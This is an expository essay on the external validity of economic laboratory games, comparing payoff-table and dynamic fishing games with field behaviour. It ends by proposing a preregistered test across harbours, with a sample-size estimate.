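The economists Steven Levitt and John List doubt that laboratory behaviour carries over to the outside world without adjustment. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, write a person's utility as

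U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v),

where W is the value of the money earned and M is the moral cost or benefit of the act. The letters stand for the action (a), the stakes (v), the strength of the social norm against the act (n), and how closely others are watching (s).

In the first bay, a crew earns 1 more by overfishing than by holding back, whatever the other boat does. If breaking the agreement feels like losing 1.5 when an experimenter is watching but only 0.5 at sea at night, the same crew will hold back in the laboratory and overfish at sea. Levitt and List expect laboratory games to exaggerate cooperation for this reason.

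In one experiment, students were reluctant to impose costs on each other in a laboratory game, but other students from the same population showed no sign of cooperating when they faced a similar dilemma over a real restaurant meal. On a British fruit farm where one worker's effort could reduce the others' pay, workers took account of this only when they could see each other's output.

A game played in real time and space leaves most of these differences in place. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list six complications from Levitt and List: scrutiny, lack of anonymity, context, stakes, the choice of participants, and artificial limits on choices and time. Moving a boat around a screen mainly addresses the limits on choices and time, and the player still knows that an experimenter is recording every move.

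Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, argue that more realistic data are not always more informative. They write an outcome as Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N), where the Xs are all its causes. The effect of changing X₁ usually depends on the values of the other Xs, in the field as much as in the laboratory.

Suppose a fine reduces overfishing by 30 percentage points where crews can see each other's catch, and by 5 where they cannot. A field study in a harbour with visible catches would find a 30-point reduction, which would overestimate the fine's effect in a harbour where catches are hidden. An experimenter who varied visibility in a simple game might find that it matters, and would then know to ask whether crews in a new harbour can see each other's catch. Falk and Heckman conclude that researchers need a model to carry findings from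 one setting to another, unless the experiment matches the people and the question of interest.

Experimenters can also answer some of the common objections. They can vary anonymity to measure the effect of being watched, and they can raise the stakes. In one game, higher wages led workers to make more effort even when participants earned the equivalent of three months' income.

Experimenters don't fully control even a small game, because players bring their own context to it. Orma players in Kenya recognised a public goods game as a *harambee*, a local collection for things such as schools and roads, and gave generously. The defection rate in a Prisoner's Dilemma changed greatly depending on whether it was called the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. When a payoff table comes without context, players supply their own, and the experimenter may not know what it is.

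### The nearest comparisons

Apparently nobody has had the same people play a payoff-table game and a dynamic resource game and then compared both with the same behaviour in the field. The closest work uses the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give to someone else. Wang and Navarro-Martinez made this game more realistic step by step. A few days later, as participants left another session, a woman with a collection bucket asked them to donate to a charity. Participants later received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded whether they followed it up.

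| Version of the game | Gave nothing in the game | Correlation with donation | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to another student | 25% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Give to a charity | 15% | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Give earned money to a charity | 47% | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Give earned money to a collector in person | 40% | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The more realistic versions of the experiment better predicted both overall behaviour in the field, where about half of the people asked gave nothing, and which individuals gave. Nearly all of the improvement came when participants had to earn the money. None of the versions predicted interest in volunteering, which was almost unrelated to donating (a correlation of 0.02 among 366 people).

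Different students played the barest and the richest versions, though the groups gave similar amounts in the field. The most realistic version also closely resembled the field donation, since in both a woman with a bucket asked for money for a well-known charity. The high correlation may therefore mostly show that people behave similarly in similar situations. No version was a social dilemma, because other people's choices did not affect the giver.

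List's earlier work with sports-card traders, which Levitt and List describe, shows that added realism can also fail to improve prediction. In a standard laboratory game, experienced traders offered better quality to buyers who paid more, although nothing obliged them to. They did the same when they sold real baseball cards in the laboratory. List then sent buyers to traders at a card show, where the traders did not know they were in an experiment. There, a higher price had little effect on quality if the buyer could not have the card graded or was unlikely to return. Using real cards made the game more like the market but did not make it better at predicting how traders behaved there, probably because traders in the laboratory still knew they were being watched.

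In *Playing nice in the sandbox*, van Klingeren (2020) had 344 people play a one-shot trust game, in which one player sends money that is tripled and the recipient can return some of it. Groups of four then played a 40-period fishing game in which heavy fishing reduced the stock. More trusting players and groups cooperated more in the fishery. The trust game therefore partly predicted behaviour in the longer game, which leaves less for the longer game to add. But van Klingeren did not compare either game with real fishing.

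Brandt, Kulesz and colleagues (2017), in *OGUMI*, present an app for experiments in which people adjust their fishing continuously as the stock changes. They argue that such experiments will lead to more accurate policy recommendations, but acknowledge that it is unclear how leaving out this interaction between fishing and the stock affects external validity, meaning how far results hold outside the experiment. In their pilot with 72 people in Bremen, stocks were higher when participants could talk face to face, as simpler experiments would suggest. The pilot did not measure behaviour in the field.

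### Forecasting people and choosing remedies

Two games could be equally good at identifying cooperative people and still lead to different advice. Suppose both correctly rank ten crews from most to least cooperative, but fines raise the catch in one game and have no effect in the other. The ranking would not help a harbour master decide whether to introduce fines, because that depends on which game correctly predicts their effect.

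The strongest reason to suspect that simple games can mislead is that fines work in many turn-based games but failed in the foraging field. Communication may also work less well outside simple experiments. Janssen and colleagues, in their work on constrained communication, report that it is less effective when resource users have less information. One explanation is that many people cooperate only if others do, so they need to see what others are doing.

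Some communities avoid that problem with rules about time. In some Alpine villages, households could cut an agreed number of trees only on a set date, then divided the wood into roughly equal stacks and assigned them at random. The rule was easy to enforce because anyone cutting on another day was breaking it. A payoff table with one simultaneous move has no dates, so researchers could not use it to find this rule. A repeated game with dated moves could include the rule without a map or real-time play.

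None of this shows that advice based on the richer games is right. Fishers who know each other may understand the purpose of a fine better than laboratory players do, and Rustagi found that monitoring helped real forest users. To find out which game leads to better advice, researchers would have to try the remedies in real communities.

### A test that would decide it

Suppose researchers want to forecast how far each crew in a group of harbours will exceed its agreed catch limit next season. They could proceed as follows:

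1. **Fix the outcome.** Before anyone plays, publish the measure, such as independently recorded landings above the limit, and the method of turning game results into forecasts.
2. **Match the payoffs.** Build a dynamic fishing game and estimate R, S, T and P from restrained and unrestrained play. Use those numbers, at the same exchange rate, in the table game.
3. **Use the same people.** Have every crew play both games in random order, with equal time for each. Include a solo round of the dynamic game to measure skill.
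4. **Compare forecasts.** Fit the forecasting method in some harbours and test it in others. Include a simple forecast based on last year's landings, which might do better than either game.
5. **Test remedies.** Run both games with and without talk and joint monitoring. Then introduce these remedies in randomly chosen harbours and check which game predicted their effects better.

Fixing the outcome in advance matters because researchers do not agree on what these games should predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) examined 52 papers from leading economics journals. Thirty-four of them named real settings that the games should relate to, 46 in all, including household bargaining, tipping and military action. If the outcome is not fixed, a researcher can dismiss a missing correlation by saying the game was never about that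 behaviour, and can easily find an analogy afterwards for one that appears.

Crews would also need to spend the same amount of time on each game. If they spent two hours on the dynamic game and five minutes on the matrix game, the dynamic game might predict better simply because it gave researchers more decisions to average. The players would also have to be people who fish, like the Colombians in the earlier threshold experiment. Language models could help test the software, but they couldn't replace these players because they have no landings to predict.

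Suppose the table's forecasts correlated with landings at 0.14, the average in the meta-analysis, and the dynamic game's at 0.30. If the two forecasts correlated with each other at 0.5, researchers would need about 290 people who played both games to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 1,100 in total if different people played each game. Crews that share a harbour influence each other, so the real numbers would be higher. To compare remedies, researchers would also need many harbours, because each harbour can try only one remedy at a time. Even Rustagi's 49 forest groups would be too few to reliably tell a correlation of 0.14 from one of 0.30.

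The dynamic game would be worth its cost to a harbour master if it predicted the effects of talk and monitoring better than the matrix game, even if it ranked crews no better. If its only advantage were a slightly better ranking of crews, and both games led to the same choice of remedy, the harbour master could use the matrix game and spend the savings on monitoring.
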